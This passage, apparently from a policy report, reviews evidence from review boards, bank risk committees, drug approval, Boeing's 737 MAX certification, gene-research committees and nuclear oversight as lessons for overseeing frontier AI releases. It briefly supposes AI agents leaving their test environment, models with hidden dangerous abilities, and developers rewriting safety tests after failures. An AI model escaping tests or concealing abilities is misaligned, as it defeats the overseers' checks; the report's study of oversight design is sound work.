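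The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal programmes for Congress, tested this system undercover from January 2008 to March 2009. Kutz (2009) reported the results to Congress in *Human Subjects Research*. His investigators invented a company, a researcher with a forged medical licence, and a device to help women heal after surgery. According to The Scientist's *Trial safety lacking, says GAO*, they based the device on a real product that the FDA had withdrawn. They sent a proposed study of the device to three private boards.

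The first board asked for simpler language in the consent form and then approved the study by seven votes to none. Its minutes called the device "probably very safe". The investigators had falsely claimed that the FDA had already cleared the device, and the board did not check the claim in the FDA's public database. Nor did it ask for the results of the animal tests mentioned in the application.

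The second board did ask for those results. An employee later called the application "junk", and the board's manager worried that the device could cause dangerous infections. The third board wanted the diagram that the surgeon would use to mark incisions, and it voted unanimously against the study. One member called it the "riskiest thing I've ever seen on this board". The investigators could not answer the two boards' questions and withdrew. But none of the three boards questioned the forged licence or the researcher's invented career.

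The public regulator, the Department of Health and Human Services, also failed GAO's test. GAO had set up a fake review board, with only a mailbox as its office, and registered it with the department. The department then approved the fake company's declaration that it would follow federal rules on human research, a step towards federal funding, even though the declaration named the fake board as the reviewer. The three employees who handled about 600 registrations and declarations a month did not check whether the information was true. Officials told GAO that more checking would not be worthwhile even if they had more staff.

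This careless public approval made the private boards' work harder. Representatives of one board that rejected the study said the company's federal approval number had made it look credible. Companies could also shop around for a lenient reviewer. The fake board advertised "Fast Approval!", and a real company sent it plans for a new site in a trial involving invasive surgery. An AI developer could not shop for an internal committee in quite this way, but if it chose the members, it could look for directors known for approving proposals.

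GAO's test shows that a board with a legal veto can approve a dangerous study without checking basic facts, but not how often this happens. The investigators chose boards that asked for relatively little initial paperwork, and such boards may be less careful than most. Even if GAO had picked the three boards at random, one approval out of three would be consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 1% to about 90%. The Scientist quotes a calculation that a million people would be at risk if 10% of the roughly 10,000 American boards were bad, but the 10% was an assumption that a test of three boards cannot confirm.

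The test could also detect only one kind of error, approving a bad study. GAO submitted nothing that deserved approval, so a board that refused everything would have passed, and the results don't show whether the two stricter boards would also have rejected a good study.

ProPublica's *Reports show weaknesses in oversight of clinical trials* identifies the first board as Coast IRB. Coast said it had thought the professional credentials of its "distinguished" members protected the system, and it promised reforms. In April it announced that it would close once other boards had taken over its studies, according to Relias Media's *IRB seals fate by approving fake protocol in federal sting*. Exposure was a severe punishment, but it came only because someone had deliberately tested the board. Before it was exposed, Coast had approved drug trials for major pharmaceutical companies.

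### Reviewers who believe their own bias

Even an honest, diligent reviewer may be wrong. *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias* (Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman, 2010) reports laboratory research in which being affiliated with someone who had an interest in the answer affected people's private judgments as well as their public statements, even when they had clear incentives to be objective. Because the private judgments matched the public statements, the paper concludes that participants believed their own biased assessments. An earlier article about company accounts, *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence* (Moore, Tetlock and colleagues, 2006), calls this kind of process "moral seduction", because professionals often do not notice how far a conflict has compromised them.

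An auditor in Gujarat who reported a reading without taking it must have known he was making it up. A bonus for accuracy or the threat of a surprise check gives such an auditor a reason to stop. These incentives give a director much less reason to change her judgment if her sincere belief that the model is safe comes partly from spending two years among people who share it. Asking her to declare her conflicts of interest or promise to be objective may not help much either.

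The Gujarat experiment is more encouraging, because the same auditors became more truthful once plants no longer chose and paid them. But those auditors were reporting instrument readings, and judging whether a model's safeguards are good enough leaves more room for sincere bias. A laboratory task also lacks the professional reputation and years of friendship that influence a real director, so the size of the effect on an actual committee is unknown.

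### From factory pipes to AI models

None of these four studies involved an AI developer. In its summary *Improving Third-Party Audits and Regulatory Compliance in India*, J-PAL, a research centre that promotes randomised trials, considers it reasonable to expect similar results if other industries adapt the Gujarat reforms. But Duflo and colleagues warn that their findings may not apply to other sectors, though they think auditors have poor incentives to tell the truth in every market for outside audits.

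The lesson about who chooses and pays the reviewer probably carries over best to AI safety committees. A public body could appoint some of a committee's members, and all developers could pay into a fund that covers their fees. Under the FRONTIER Act, lenient verifiers could lose their licences, but that threat is less reassuring on its own. Gujarat's auditors already faced a similar threat, but the regulator rarely had an independent measurement that would expose a false report.

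Random assignment would be harder to copy. Duflo and colleagues suggest keeping an auditor with the same client for more than a year when the client's business takes a long time to learn. A safety committee would need at least that long to understand how a developer trains and tests its models, but the longer its members stayed, the more they might come to think like management. Rechecking a random fifth of readings worked across hundreds of plants, but a developer that released five models a year would face only one recheck a year on average, so a regulator would do better to recheck every release decision.

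The largest difference is that nobody can remeasure catastrophic risk the way the colleges remeasured pollution. The colleges tested for the same pollutants at the same places as the auditors, usually within a couple of weeks, and compared the results with a legal limit. A second team reviewing an AI model may miss the same danger as the committee. Paying reviewers for agreement, as Gujarat did, could make this more likely by encouraging them to use the same tests.

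Evidence of danger is easier to recheck than evidence of safety. If one tester gets past a model's safeguards, another can repeat the steps and see whether they work. Rechecks could therefore expose a committee that ignored a known danger or a developer that reported tests it never ran, but they would be much less effective at revealing a danger that nobody had found.

Planting faults would avoid part of this problem. Duflo and colleagues cite a theoretical proposal in which an overseer secretly changes something at random and sees whether the inspector reports it. GAO's test was similar because its investigators knew the right answer before the boards voted. An AI regulator could put a false claim into a safety case, or give auditors a model trained to have a hidden dangerous ability and kept on a secure computer. It could also include sound cases to see whether reviewers wrongly stop them.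 With enough trials, the regulator could estimate how often reviewers make each kind of error, but only for the kinds of fault it thought to plant.

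## Statistical studies of banks, medicines and factories

Nobody has assigned safety committees to companies at random, as the researchers in Gujarat did with auditors and plants. The nearest substitute for such an experiment comes from American banking, where the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 required large banks to set up risk committees on their boards. Some banks already had one, so economists could compare them with the banks that had to create one.

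### Banks that chose strong controls

Research on the years before the mandate was encouraging. *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk* (Ellul and Yerramilli, 2012) scored 72 bank holding companies (companies that own one or more banks) on how important risk management was within the company and how well the board oversaw it. Together they held 78% of the US banking system's assets at the end of 2007. A company would score highly if it had a powerful executive in charge of company-wide risk and directors who knew finance and met often.

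The two economists compared these scores with *tail risk*, a bank's average share-price loss on the worst 5% of trading days in a year (about 13 days). Banks with higher scores in 2005 and 2006 had lower tail risk, fewer bad loans and higher profits during the financial crisis of 2007 and 2008. The link between scores and tail risk also holds from 1995 to 2010, even within the same bank across different years.

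But these banks chose their own controls. A cautious bank may avoid risky loans and also hire a strong risk officer, in which case giving the same officer to a reckless bank might change nothing. Ellul and Yerramilli found some signs of this. Banks that suffered most in the Russian financial crisis of 1998 still had weaker controls than other banks over the next eleven years.

The bias can also run the other way. A bank that plans to take large risks has more reason to pay for strong controls, and this would make the controls look less effective than they are. Ellul and Yerramilli used further statistical tests to separate the effect of the controls from the reasons banks adopt them. They concluded that changes in a bank's appetite for risk could not explain the whole result, but conceded that the two are very hard to tell apart. The same problem will affect any comparison of AI developers.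 A company that volunteers to give its safety committee a veto is probably more careful to begin with, so its good record would not show what the committee would achieve at a less careful company.

### Banks that had no choice

Dodd-Frank required every publicly traded bank holding company with at least $10 billion in assets to have a risk committee, and those with at least $50 billion to have a chief risk officer as well. The committee had to be separate from other board committees, have an independent chair and meet at least quarterly. All its members had to understand risk management, and at least one had to be an expert in it.

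*Causal Impact of Risk Oversight Functions on Bank Risk* (Balasubramanyan, Daniel and colleagues, 2019) compared how risk changed after Dodd-Frank passed at banks that lacked a committee and at banks that already had one. Both groups faced the law's other rules, so the comparison should cancel out the effects of those rules, provided they affected both groups equally. The study also compared banks just above and just below the $10 billion threshold. Banks became less risky after the law passed, but those that had to add a committee improved no more than the others.

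The researchers later extended the data to 2018 and ran 120 versions of the analysis, using different measures of risk and different comparison groups. *What Dodd-Frank Tells Us About the Impact of Risk Oversight Functions* (2023), their summary on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, reports that having a committee or risk officer was associated with significantly lower risk in 3% of the versions and significantly higher risk in 14%. The other 83% showed no clear effect. If the versions were independent and used the usual 5% standard of significance, chance alone would produce about 2.5% in each direction, close to the 3% that showed lower risk. The 14% is harder to attribute to chance, but the versions reuse the same banks, so it is weak evidence that committees do harm.

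This result conflicts less with the earlier one than it seems to, because the two studies measured different things. Ellul and Yerramilli measured how strong a bank's risk management was, and under their broad definitions every bank in the sample had some kind of risk committee. Balasubramanyan and colleagues measured whether a bank had the kind of committee the law required. They could check its chair and its meetings, but found it impossible to judge objectively whether its members understood risk. A legislature can easily require a committee to exist, but it has much the same difficulty ensuring that the committee is good.

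Jiang and Ji (2023), in *Risk management committee and bank performance*, reached the opposite conclusion from the same law. They used an *instrumental variable*, a statistical method that isolates the part of a change that comes from an outside cause, here the mandate. They estimated that new committees reduced risk, and that committees with more members, more independent members and more meetings reduced it further. Because the finding depends this much on the method, it should not settle the question either way, but the disagreement makes it hard to argue that a compulsory committee reliably reduces risk by a large amount.

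A third team, Stulz, Tompkins and colleagues (2026), offers a possible reason for the mandate's disappointing results in *Why Do Bank Boards Have Risk Committees?*. The team also found no fall in risk at banks that the law forced to adopt a committee, but banks that had adopted one voluntarily did better in some respects. They lost less on their worst days, although their share prices varied more overall. Those whose committees had more risk expertise also had fewer bad assets and earned more for the risk they took.

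The mandate had weak results because not every bank needs a risk committee. A bank that mostly lends to households and small firms can track its risks through ordinary accounts, which its audit committee already checks. A bank that trades derivatives relies on forecasts of possible losses that no accountant produces, and someone on the board has to check whether those forecasts are reliable. Dodd-Frank required both kinds of bank to have a risk committee. A frontier developer is much more like the second kind, because its board depends on specialised tests that are not in its accounts. The weak results may therefore understate what a committee could do at an AI company.

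However, the theory concerns what is good for shareholders. Directors who trust their bank's forecasts may reasonably let it take more risk, which counts as a success under the theory. Similarly, better tests might lead a safety committee to approve a release it would otherwise have delayed. Whether that was good for the public would depend on whether the committee took the public's losses into account.

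Stulz and colleagues also interviewed the chairs of 14 bank risk committees for more than an hour each. The chairs said their committees were active and questioned management, but that tasks required by regulators took up much of their agendas. Chairs are not neutral judges of their own committees, but their complaint about time is believable. It suggests that a mandate could defeat its own purpose, because each task the law requires leaves directors less time for dangers it doesn't mention.

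### When outside supervision weakened

Bank supervisors read the minutes of risk committees and often meet their chairs, so a bank's committee is also a way for a public body to learn about the bank and influence it. An earlier version of the study, Stulz, Tompkins and colleagues (2022), cites separate research showing that banks take less risk when supervisors pay them more attention.

In 2018 Congress loosened outside oversight of many large banks. Yilmaz (2023) compared affected and unaffected bank holding companies from 2015 to early 2020. The affected banks became riskier, both individually and for the financial system, while their profits and market value rose and their compliance costs fell.

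The same law raised the size at which a bank must have a risk committee from $10 billion in assets to $50 billion. The affected banks in Yilmaz's study had between $50 billion and $250 billion, so they still had to keep their committees, which evidently did not make up for the loss of outside supervision. Silicon Valley Bank, which failed in 2023, also had a risk committee, as Today's General Counsel's *Is Deference to Risk Committees Hazardous?* (2023) points out. The main weakness of Yilmaz's comparison is that it covers less than two years after the change and ends in the quarter when the pandemic reached financial markets.

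### Factories that promised and factories that had to plan

After a leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in 1984, the chemical industry's main American trade association made its members adopt safety and environmental codes called Responsible Care, but set no explicit penalties for ignoring them. King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, used the federal inventory of toxic releases to compare members with other chemical companies from 1987 to 1996. They found that members reduced their pollution more slowly than non-members.

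One explanation is that poor performers joined to improve their reputation and then did little. However, companies chose whether to join, so the comparison has the same weakness as the early research on banks. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does Industry Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, tried to correct for this and still found that membership raised toxicity-weighted pollution by about 16% compared with similar plants outside the programme.

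*Testing the Effects of Self-Regulation on Industrial Accidents* (2013), by the same two economists, estimated that the programme cut accidents at members' plants by about two-thirds. A plausible reason the programme seemed to work better against accidents than against pollution is that an explosion destroys the company's own equipment and may kill its own workers, while most of the harm from pollution falls on the neighbours. If so, AI developers left to themselves would be quicker to prevent the theft of a model than its misuse against strangers.

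Laws that require planning have a better record. From the late 1980s, more than a dozen American states required factories that used large amounts of toxic chemicals to study their own processes and write plans for using or releasing less. Most of these laws did not require a factory to carry out its plan. Such planning laws, like laws requiring a safety committee, are management-based regulation. *Are Management-Based Regulations Effective?* (Bennear, 2007) compared about 31,000 plants in states with and without planning laws. Plants that had to plan cut their releases by roughly 30% more than the others, and the effect lasted about six years.

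That is an encouraging result for a law that mainly made companies examine their own operations. A factory manager who has never measured how much solvent the plant wastes may find that using less of it saves money. But the gain may be smaller in AI, because a developer that discovers a dangerous capability seldom makes money by delaying the release. The 30% figure is also uncertain, because factories reported their own releases and the states that passed these laws may have differed in other ways, such as public concern about pollution. The effect faded after six years, which suggests that plants made the cheap improvements first.

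Short and Toffel (2010), in *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, studied when companies keep a promise to police themselves. They followed American industrial plants covered by the Clean Air Act from 1993 to 2003. Some of these plants had committed to finding, reporting and correcting their own violations. Plants were more likely to follow through when regulators watched them and their competitors closely, and less likely when they had made the promise under an explicit threat of punishment or had a history of breaking the rules.

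Regulators do not choose which plants to watch at random, so the apparent effect of surveillance may partly reflect differences between the plants they watch and those they don't. Even so, the pattern fits the banking finding that an internal body is more useful when outsiders are watching. It also means that self-policing works least well at the companies that most need to change. If a reckless developer accepted a committee only to escape a harsher law, two of the conditions under which promises failed would be present.

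### Medicines and the deadline

In the 1980s, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) often took years to review a new drug. Under the Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992, companies pay fees that let the agency hire more reviewers, and in return the agency aims to finish most reviews by a deadline. Darrow, Avorn and Kesselheim (2020) report in *FDA Approval and Regulation of Pharmaceuticals, 1983–2018* that review times fell from more than three years in 1983 to less than one year in 2017. The time from the start of human testing to approval stayed at about eight years, because the trials take up most of it.

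The deadlines also affected when officials made decisions. *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn, 2008) found that approvals bunched in the weeks just before a deadline. It compared drugs that the FDA approved in the last two months before the deadline with drugs it approved at other times. In the original figures, the odds that a drug would later leave the market for safety reasons were 5.5 times as high for those approved just before the deadline, and the odds of a later severe warning were 4.4 times as high. Daniel Carpenter, the first author, later wrote the comparison between drug and AI approval with Carson Ezell.

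These estimates were imprecise because very few drugs are withdrawn. The 95% confidence interval for withdrawals ran from 1.3 to 27.8 times. FDA officials also disputed the data in a letter to the journal, and Carpenter's team corrected errors but stood by its conclusion. A larger analysis, *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2012), again linked approvals just before the deadline to more safety problems.

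*Postmarket Safety Events Among Novel Therapeutics* (Downing, Shah and colleagues, 2017), a later study by separate researchers, found a similar but smaller effect. It followed 222 medicines that the FDA approved from 2001 to 2010. About a third had a later safety problem, usually a new warning, and only three left the market. Problems were 1.9 times as frequent among medicines approved close to a deadline, but less than half as frequent among those reviewed in under 200 days. The quickest reviews may have been the easy cases, but the results suggest that problems come from rushing difficult decisions near a deadline, and that a fast review can be a good one.

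Philipson, Berndt and colleagues (2005), in *Assessing the Safety and Efficacy of the FDA*, estimated that faster access to new drugs saved between 140,000 and 310,000 years of life. Their extreme upper bound for the years lost to drugs later withdrawn for safety reasons was 56,000. On these figures, the benefit of faster access clearly exceeded the harm. However, the estimate of harm excludes drugs that stayed on sale with stronger warnings, and the estimated benefit depends on how much better the new drugs were than the old ones.

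These studies compare faster approval with slower approval, not approval with no approval, so they bear mainly on how to design a regulator. The FDA got more reviewers and a deadline at the same time, but a legislature could pay for more reviewers without setting a deadline. If it did set one, it could choose what happens when the regulator misses it. A drug stays off the market if the FDA misses its deadline, whereas under OpenAI's proposal a developer could release a model if the government's testers were late. That would put the testers under even more pressure to finish a hard case in the last few days.

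A regulator funded by the companies it oversees may come to serve their interests, a problem known as capture. According to Darrow and colleagues, industry fees covered about 80% of the salaries of the FDA staff who reviewed new drugs by 2018. A company owes its application fee whether or not the drug is approved, so an official earns nothing by approving it. But Congress has to renew the fees every five years, and the FDA negotiates its performance targets with the industry each time, which gives companies a say in how quickly the agency works.

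Officials may also hope to work for the companies later. Bien and Prasad (2016), in *Future Jobs of FDA's Haematology-Oncology Reviewers*, traced 26 reviewers of cancer and blood drugs who had left the FDA and found that 15 of them went on to work or consult for the drug industry. The study didn't test whether the prospect of these jobs made reviewers lenient. This is easier to test at patent offices, which make enough decisions for a statistical comparison. Tabakovic and Wollmann (2018), in *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?*, found that American patent examiners granted significantly more patents to the firms that later hired them. Granting a doubtful patent is less serious than approving a dangerous model, but the gap between government and industry pay in AI could make the temptation stronger.

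### From countable harms to rare ones

These studies give little support to a compulsory committee by itself. The best evidence for internal controls comes from companies that chose them or, in Bennear's factories, from laws that required planning about harms the state could count. The studies give some indirect support to government approval, because a well-staffed drug regulator became much faster and the benefit was probably larger than the loss in safety. The case for having both a committee and an approval office is the strongest of the three, but it rests on comparisons of more and less supervision, not on any study of the two together.

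These studies depend on harms that happen often enough to be counted. Even withdrawals of medicines were too rare for a precise estimate. Past harms are also a poor guide to the worst that could happen. Carpenter and Ezell warn against what the writer Nassim Taleb calls the Lucretius problem, the belief that nothing can be worse than the worst event on record.

Suppose six AI developers each release five models a year for ten years. If each release carried a 1-in-10,000 chance of catastrophe, the chance that all 300 passed without one would be 97%. If the danger were ten times greater, that chance would still be 74%. Ten years without a catastrophe would therefore provide almost no evidence of which form of oversight was safer.

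Findings about how people behave probably transfer to AI better than the size of any effect. Officials are likely to rush before a deadline, and companies to neglect promises that nobody checks, whatever the product is. A regulator could also count smaller AI failures, such as safeguards that testers got past or agents that left their test environment, but it would have to choose carefully which failures to count. Responsible Care seems to have reduced accidents while pollution rose, so counting only accidents would have made the programme look like a success.

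## Case histories from aviation, gene research, banking and nuclear power

Official investigators can sometimes tell whether a reviewer overlooked a danger or knew about it and kept quiet, because they can read internal emails and question the people who wrote them. A count of accidents does not reveal which happened. In the United States, aviation, gene research, banking and nuclear power each divide safety decisions between insiders and a public body in a different way.

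### Boeing employees who approve designs for the government

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must approve the design of every American airliner before an airline can fly it. The agency does not have enough engineers to check everything, so the law lets it delegate. A manufacturer sets up a unit of its own employees to check parts of the design against federal rules. They must represent the FAA in this work, although the manufacturer still pays their salaries and controls their careers.

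The FAA intended to delegate well-understood, low-risk items and keep new or safety-critical ones, according to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). In 2013 the agency delegated 28 of the 87 certification tasks (about a third) for the 737 MAX, a new version of an airliner first certified in 1967, to Boeing's employees. By November 2016, four months before the FAA approved the aircraft, they had 79 of 91 tasks (87%).

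Democratic staff wrote the House report, and Boeing disputed parts of it. But the staff had about 600,000 pages of records, and the department's inspector general later confirmed several of the report's main points in milder language.

### The software that the FAA did not understand

The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, which made it less stable in some conditions. To compensate, Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which could push the aircraft's nose down without a command from the pilots. It relied on a single sensor that measured the angle of the oncoming air. If the sensor was wrong, MCAS could push the nose down repeatedly while the pilots struggled to raise it.

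Boeing had early warnings about the software. In November 2012 one of its test pilots took more than ten seconds to respond when the software activated unexpectedly in a simulator, and found the result "catastrophic". Federal guidelines assume that pilots respond within four seconds. In December 2015 a Boeing employee who represented the FAA asked in an email whether one faulty sensor could mislead the software, but Boeing kept the single sensor.

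At a meeting in 2013, Boeing employees worried that calling MCAS a new function might lead to more certification work and more pilot training. They agreed to describe it to outsiders as an addition to an older system, and an employee representing the FAA approved the plan. Boeing did give the FAA information about MCAS, some of which called it new. The agency therefore knew that the software existed, but did not understand how much it could do.

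Four of the employees representing the FAA knew about the ten-second test. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure found no evidence that any of them told the agency, and no rule specifically required them to. They raised some of their other concerns inside Boeing, but managers did not properly address those concerns. A committee that can report a danger only to the company's management would have the same weakness.

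The FAA made its own mistakes. On the morning of March 30, 2016, two Boeing executives approved a redesign that let MCAS act at lower speeds. About three hours later, Boeing's chief technical pilot for the 737 asked an FAA official for permission to remove MCAS from the flight manual. The official agreed without knowing about the redesign. Investigators could not determine whether the Boeing pilot knew about it.

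A Lion Air 737 MAX crashed in Indonesia in October 2018, and another MAX crashed in Ethiopia in March 2019. The crashes killed all 346 people on board the two planes. In both, a false sensor reading had activated MCAS. The Department of Transportation's Office of Inspector General concluded that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established certification process. However, the FAA did not fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash. Boeing held much of the real authority over the design, although the FAA had kept formal authority.

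### Pressure on both sides

Boeing was competing with Airbus's new A320neo, and senior managers of the MAX programme kept a countdown clock in their conference room. They also wanted to promise airlines that pilots of the older 737 could switch to the MAX without simulator training. In a 2016 company survey, 39% of the responding employees who represented the FAA perceived "undue pressure", and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it.

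Giving the FAA more work would not necessarily have solved the problem, because its managers had sometimes sided with Boeing against their own experts, as they did over a rudder cable on the MAX and lightning protection on the 787. In a draft survey of FAA staff in 2020, 56% of those in aircraft certification thought outsiders had too much influence on the agency and that this affected safety.

The public reviewer can also repeat the company's mistake. After a battery fire on a 787 in 2013, the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents, found that Boeing's safety assessment had not considered the most severe effects of such a fire. The FAA had reviewed the assessment without noticing the gap. Overlapping errors like this make a second reviewer much less useful, and this one occurred even though the FAA had a legal veto.

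### What changed in aviation

The Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which Congress passed in 2020, requires manufacturers to tell the FAA about systems that can change an aircraft's flight path without direct input from the pilot. This closes the gap through which the test result had been lost. The law also gives the FAA a say in which employees may act for it, and it required a standard for *safety management systems*, a manufacturer's procedures for finding and controlling its own risks. Congress kept delegation but strengthened both the public regulator and the internal controls.

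The FAA's independence from Boeing was hard to achieve even after the crashes. A staff investigation by the Senate Commerce Committee, then under Republican leadership, concluded that Boeing had inappropriately influenced FAA tests during the recertification of the MAX. The tests measured how quickly pilots in a simulator reacted to an MCAS failure. Officials who test an AI model before release would need control of the test conditions as well as access to the model.

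The 2020 law also created a panel of outside experts, which gave the FAA 27 findings and 53 recommendations in February 2024. Koenig (2024) reported that the panel saw a "disconnect" between Boeing's senior managers and its workers. Employees who checked aircraft doubted that they could raise problems without retaliation, and constant changes to safety procedures confused them. Five years after the second crash, Boeing had a written safety management system, but staff did not thoroughly understand it, a finding the Senate Commerce Committee highlighted.

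The panel asked for a process for investigating safety concerns that was independent enough for employees to trust, and it gave Boeing six months to produce a plan, according to FLYING's *FAA Critical of Boeing Safety Culture*. In September 2024 the FAA accepted all 53 recommendations, as it announced in its *Review Panel’s Final Report on Organization Designation Authorizations* (2024). Of these, 44 were for Boeing, seven for the FAA and two for both.

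The FAA still delegates authority, and in September 2025 it even returned a power it had taken away, letting Boeing issue airworthiness certificates for some new 737 MAX and 787 aircraft in alternate weeks. These certificates confirm that a particular aircraft matches the approved design and is safe to fly, so issuing them is a smaller power than approving the design itself.

The Department of Transportation OIG made 14 recommendations about certification and still lists two as open, including one to update the rule for new versions of old aircraft. Under that rule, FAA reviewers of the MAX concentrated on the changes and what the changes directly affected, and nobody thoroughly examined how MCAS would interact with the rest of the aircraft and its crew. A law on frontier models would face the same problem whenever a developer presented a more capable model as an update.

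### Gene research and the move to local committees

In the early 1970s scientists learned to join DNA from different organisms, and some of them feared that altered bacteria could escape from a laboratory and spread disease. In June 1976 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, issued guidelines that required each institution to have a local biosafety committee. A central body, the Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee, advised NIH, which kept the power to approve some kinds of experiment. At first the guidelines prohibited deliberately releasing altered organisms into the environment.

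The National Library of Medicine's *The Controversy over the Regulation of Recombinant DNA Research, 1975-1981* explains that NIH had the expertise and money to set laboratory standards. NIH director Donald Fredrickson estimated that the controversy took a third to half of his working hours between 1976 and 1978. Scientists including the biochemist Erwin Chargaff warned against regulation by NIH. An agency that funds a field of research wants the research to succeed, so NIH had a conflict of interest even though it sold nothing.

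Institutions had to follow NIH's recombinant DNA guidelines to receive federal money, but the guidelines were not law. Congress never passed the proposals to extend them to private industry, though some companies submitted their work voluntarily. Because NIH did not have to go through the procedure for a federal regulation, it could amend the guidelines quickly. It did so about every three months after a major revision in 1978, which had itself been slow and bitter.

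Much of the review work soon moved from NIH to the local committees. About 80% of studies used the same laboratory strain of the bacterium *E. coli*, K-12. In 1980 many researchers who used it only had to notify their local committee instead of sending NIH the details of their experiments, according to the Congressional Research Service (1982). Later that year NIH relaxed its physical containment requirements. The local reviewers also helped to reduce the amount of review. In July 1981, after their representatives had written to request a change, the central committee voted to exempt research with K-12 and a few other hosts.

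The decision to relax the rules could be a sign of capture, or of sensible people who had learned that the danger was smaller than they had feared. By then, scientists had done years of experiments without a known outbreak. This record supports the decision but provides little evidence of how well the committees worked, because harmless experiments would have caused no outbreak under any form of oversight.

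NIH kept central review of human gene therapy for much longer, but the FDA also had to approve the trials and, unlike NIH, had statutory authority. NIH's *Recombinant DNA Research* (1996) proposed abolishing the agency's central committee and leaving approval entirely to the FDA. The committee survived as an adviser. In 2019 NIH stopped reviewing individual trials, reasoning that no other area of clinical research had to report to both agencies and that a robust system for overseeing trials already existed. Local committees still review the trials' biosafety.

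Local committees are close to the laboratories, but most of their members may work for the institution that receives the grants. NIH requires at least five members, including at least two from outside the institution who represent the surrounding community. Since June 2025 NIH has also required committees to publish their meeting minutes, and that year it began a wider effort to modernise biosafety oversight. Outsiders can now read how a committee reached a decision, but the experiment may have begun by the time the minutes appear.

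NIH began by controlling decisions centrally, then gave them up one category at a time. A government could treat AI models the same way, requiring approval for all frontier models at first and later leaving familiar types to each developer's committee. But thousands of experiments used the same E. coli strain, K-12, so each safe result was evidence about the next experiment. A new frontier model has abilities its predecessor lacked, so the predecessor's good record is weaker evidence that the new model is safe.

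### Silicon Valley Bank had a committee and a supervisor

Silicon Valley Bank's board had a risk committee, as required, and the Federal Reserve was the bank's main federal supervisor. The bank took deposits largely from technology companies and their investors and put much of the money into long-term bonds, which lost value when interest rates rose in 2022. On March 9, 2023, frightened customers withdrew about $42 billion. Regulators closed the bank the next day.

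Seven weeks later the Federal Reserve (2023) published a review of its own supervision. The review concluded first that the bank's directors and managers had failed to manage their risks. The bank had no chief risk officer for about eight months of 2022, and managers did not give the board adequate information. When the bank's model showed more interest-rate risk than its limits allowed, managers changed an assumption about how long customers would leave their deposits. This lowered the measured risk even though the bank still owned the same bonds. An AI developer could similarly change a safety test after a model had failed it.

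Supervisors did not fully appreciate how vulnerable Silicon Valley Bank had become as it grew, and when they found weaknesses, they did not do enough to make the bank correct them. Michael Barr, who led the review, says that supervisors "failed to take forceful enough action" (Zahn, 2023, *Federal Reserve says it 'failed' in run up to Silicon Valley Bank*). They rated the bank's governance satisfactory from 2017 to 2021 despite repeatedly noting poor risk management. When the bank failed, it had 31 unresolved supervisory findings, about three times as many as similar banks.

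The two failures probably made each other worse. Supervisors left it to the bank to correct the faults they had found, and the board did not make management do it. Years of satisfactory ratings may also have reassured the directors. A director who wanted to challenge the chief executive would have had to explain why she was more worried than the Federal Reserve. This second effect is harder to establish because it depends on what the directors privately thought.

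The supervisors were under political and institutional pressure too. After Congress loosened the rules for mid-sized banks in 2018, the Federal Reserve exempted all but the biggest banks from strict scrutiny. Its culture also became less assertive, which KQED reports as one of the explanations in the Fed's review of Silicon Valley Bank's failure. *The Fed's Report on the Failure of Silicon Valley Bank*, by bankregblog, calls such conclusions the most interesting in the review but also the vaguest. An official who feels discouraged from being strict may leave no written record of it.

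Barr also had a reason to blame the earlier policy, because he favoured stricter rules and had replaced Randal Quarles, who oversaw the 2019 changes. The American Action Forum, a think tank, disputes the emphasis on the 2018 law and points instead to inflation and the Federal Reserve's interest rate increases. Even the review says, in a passage quoted in Reg Report's *Bank’s board, EGRRCPA, supervision lapses played key roles in failure of SVB* (2023), that stricter requirements might not have prevented the failure, though they would probably have made the bank more resilient.

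After Silicon Valley Bank failed, the Federal Reserve signalled new rules for mid-sized banks and changes in how it supervised them, according to Semafor's *Fed says it shares blame for Silicon Valley Bank’s collapse*. But the rules were only part of the problem, because supervisors had already identified serious weaknesses and did not use their powers in time. The Secretary of Commerce could likewise fail to use the FRONTIER Act's emergency power.

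### Three layers at a nuclear plant

An American nuclear plant needs a licence from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which inspects the plant and can order it to shut down. Inside the company, a committee of plant staff reviews changes that affect safety, and a second committee, often with outside experts, checks the first one's work. After the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, the industry also set up its own inspector, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which sends teams of experienced operators to examine each plant.

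INPO cannot revoke a licence, but it can put pressure on a company in other ways. It ranks the plants from best to worst in front of their chief executives, according to Reliabilityweb's *Learning from the Transformation of Commercial Nuclear Power*. The session is closed, so people who live near the lowest-ranked plant do not learn of its position. INPO's ratings also affect what a plant pays for insurance. Devanney, a critic of the NRC, thinks that a plant outside INPO would find it nearly impossible to get insurance.

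The companies accept this because they think a disaster at one plant would damage them all. In his 1994 book about INPO, Joseph Rees called them "hostages of each other". Frontier AI developers might come to feel the same way if they expected one catastrophe to bring a ban on everyone's models. But they compete for the same customers, whereas most utilities of that time served separate regions and so had less to lose by sharing what they knew.

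Industry slides published by CSIS, a Washington think tank, compare the performance of a typical nuclear plant in the 1980s with that of one about 30 years after INPO began. Output rose from 63% of the maximum possible to 91%, automatic emergency shutdowns fell from seven a year to none, and radiation exposure fell to a sixth of its earlier level.

INPO does not deserve all the credit, because the NRC also changed its rules after Three Mile Island, equipment improved, and some weak plants closed. *The Nexus Between Safety and Operational Performance in the US Nuclear Industry* (2020), published by NEI, the industry's trade association, credits the companies' safety culture, the NRC, INPO and the NRC's greater focus on the most serious risks, but does not separate their effects. None of the figures shows the effect of the internal committees alone. An unplanned shutdown also costs the owner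 money, so some of this improvement was in the companies' own interest.

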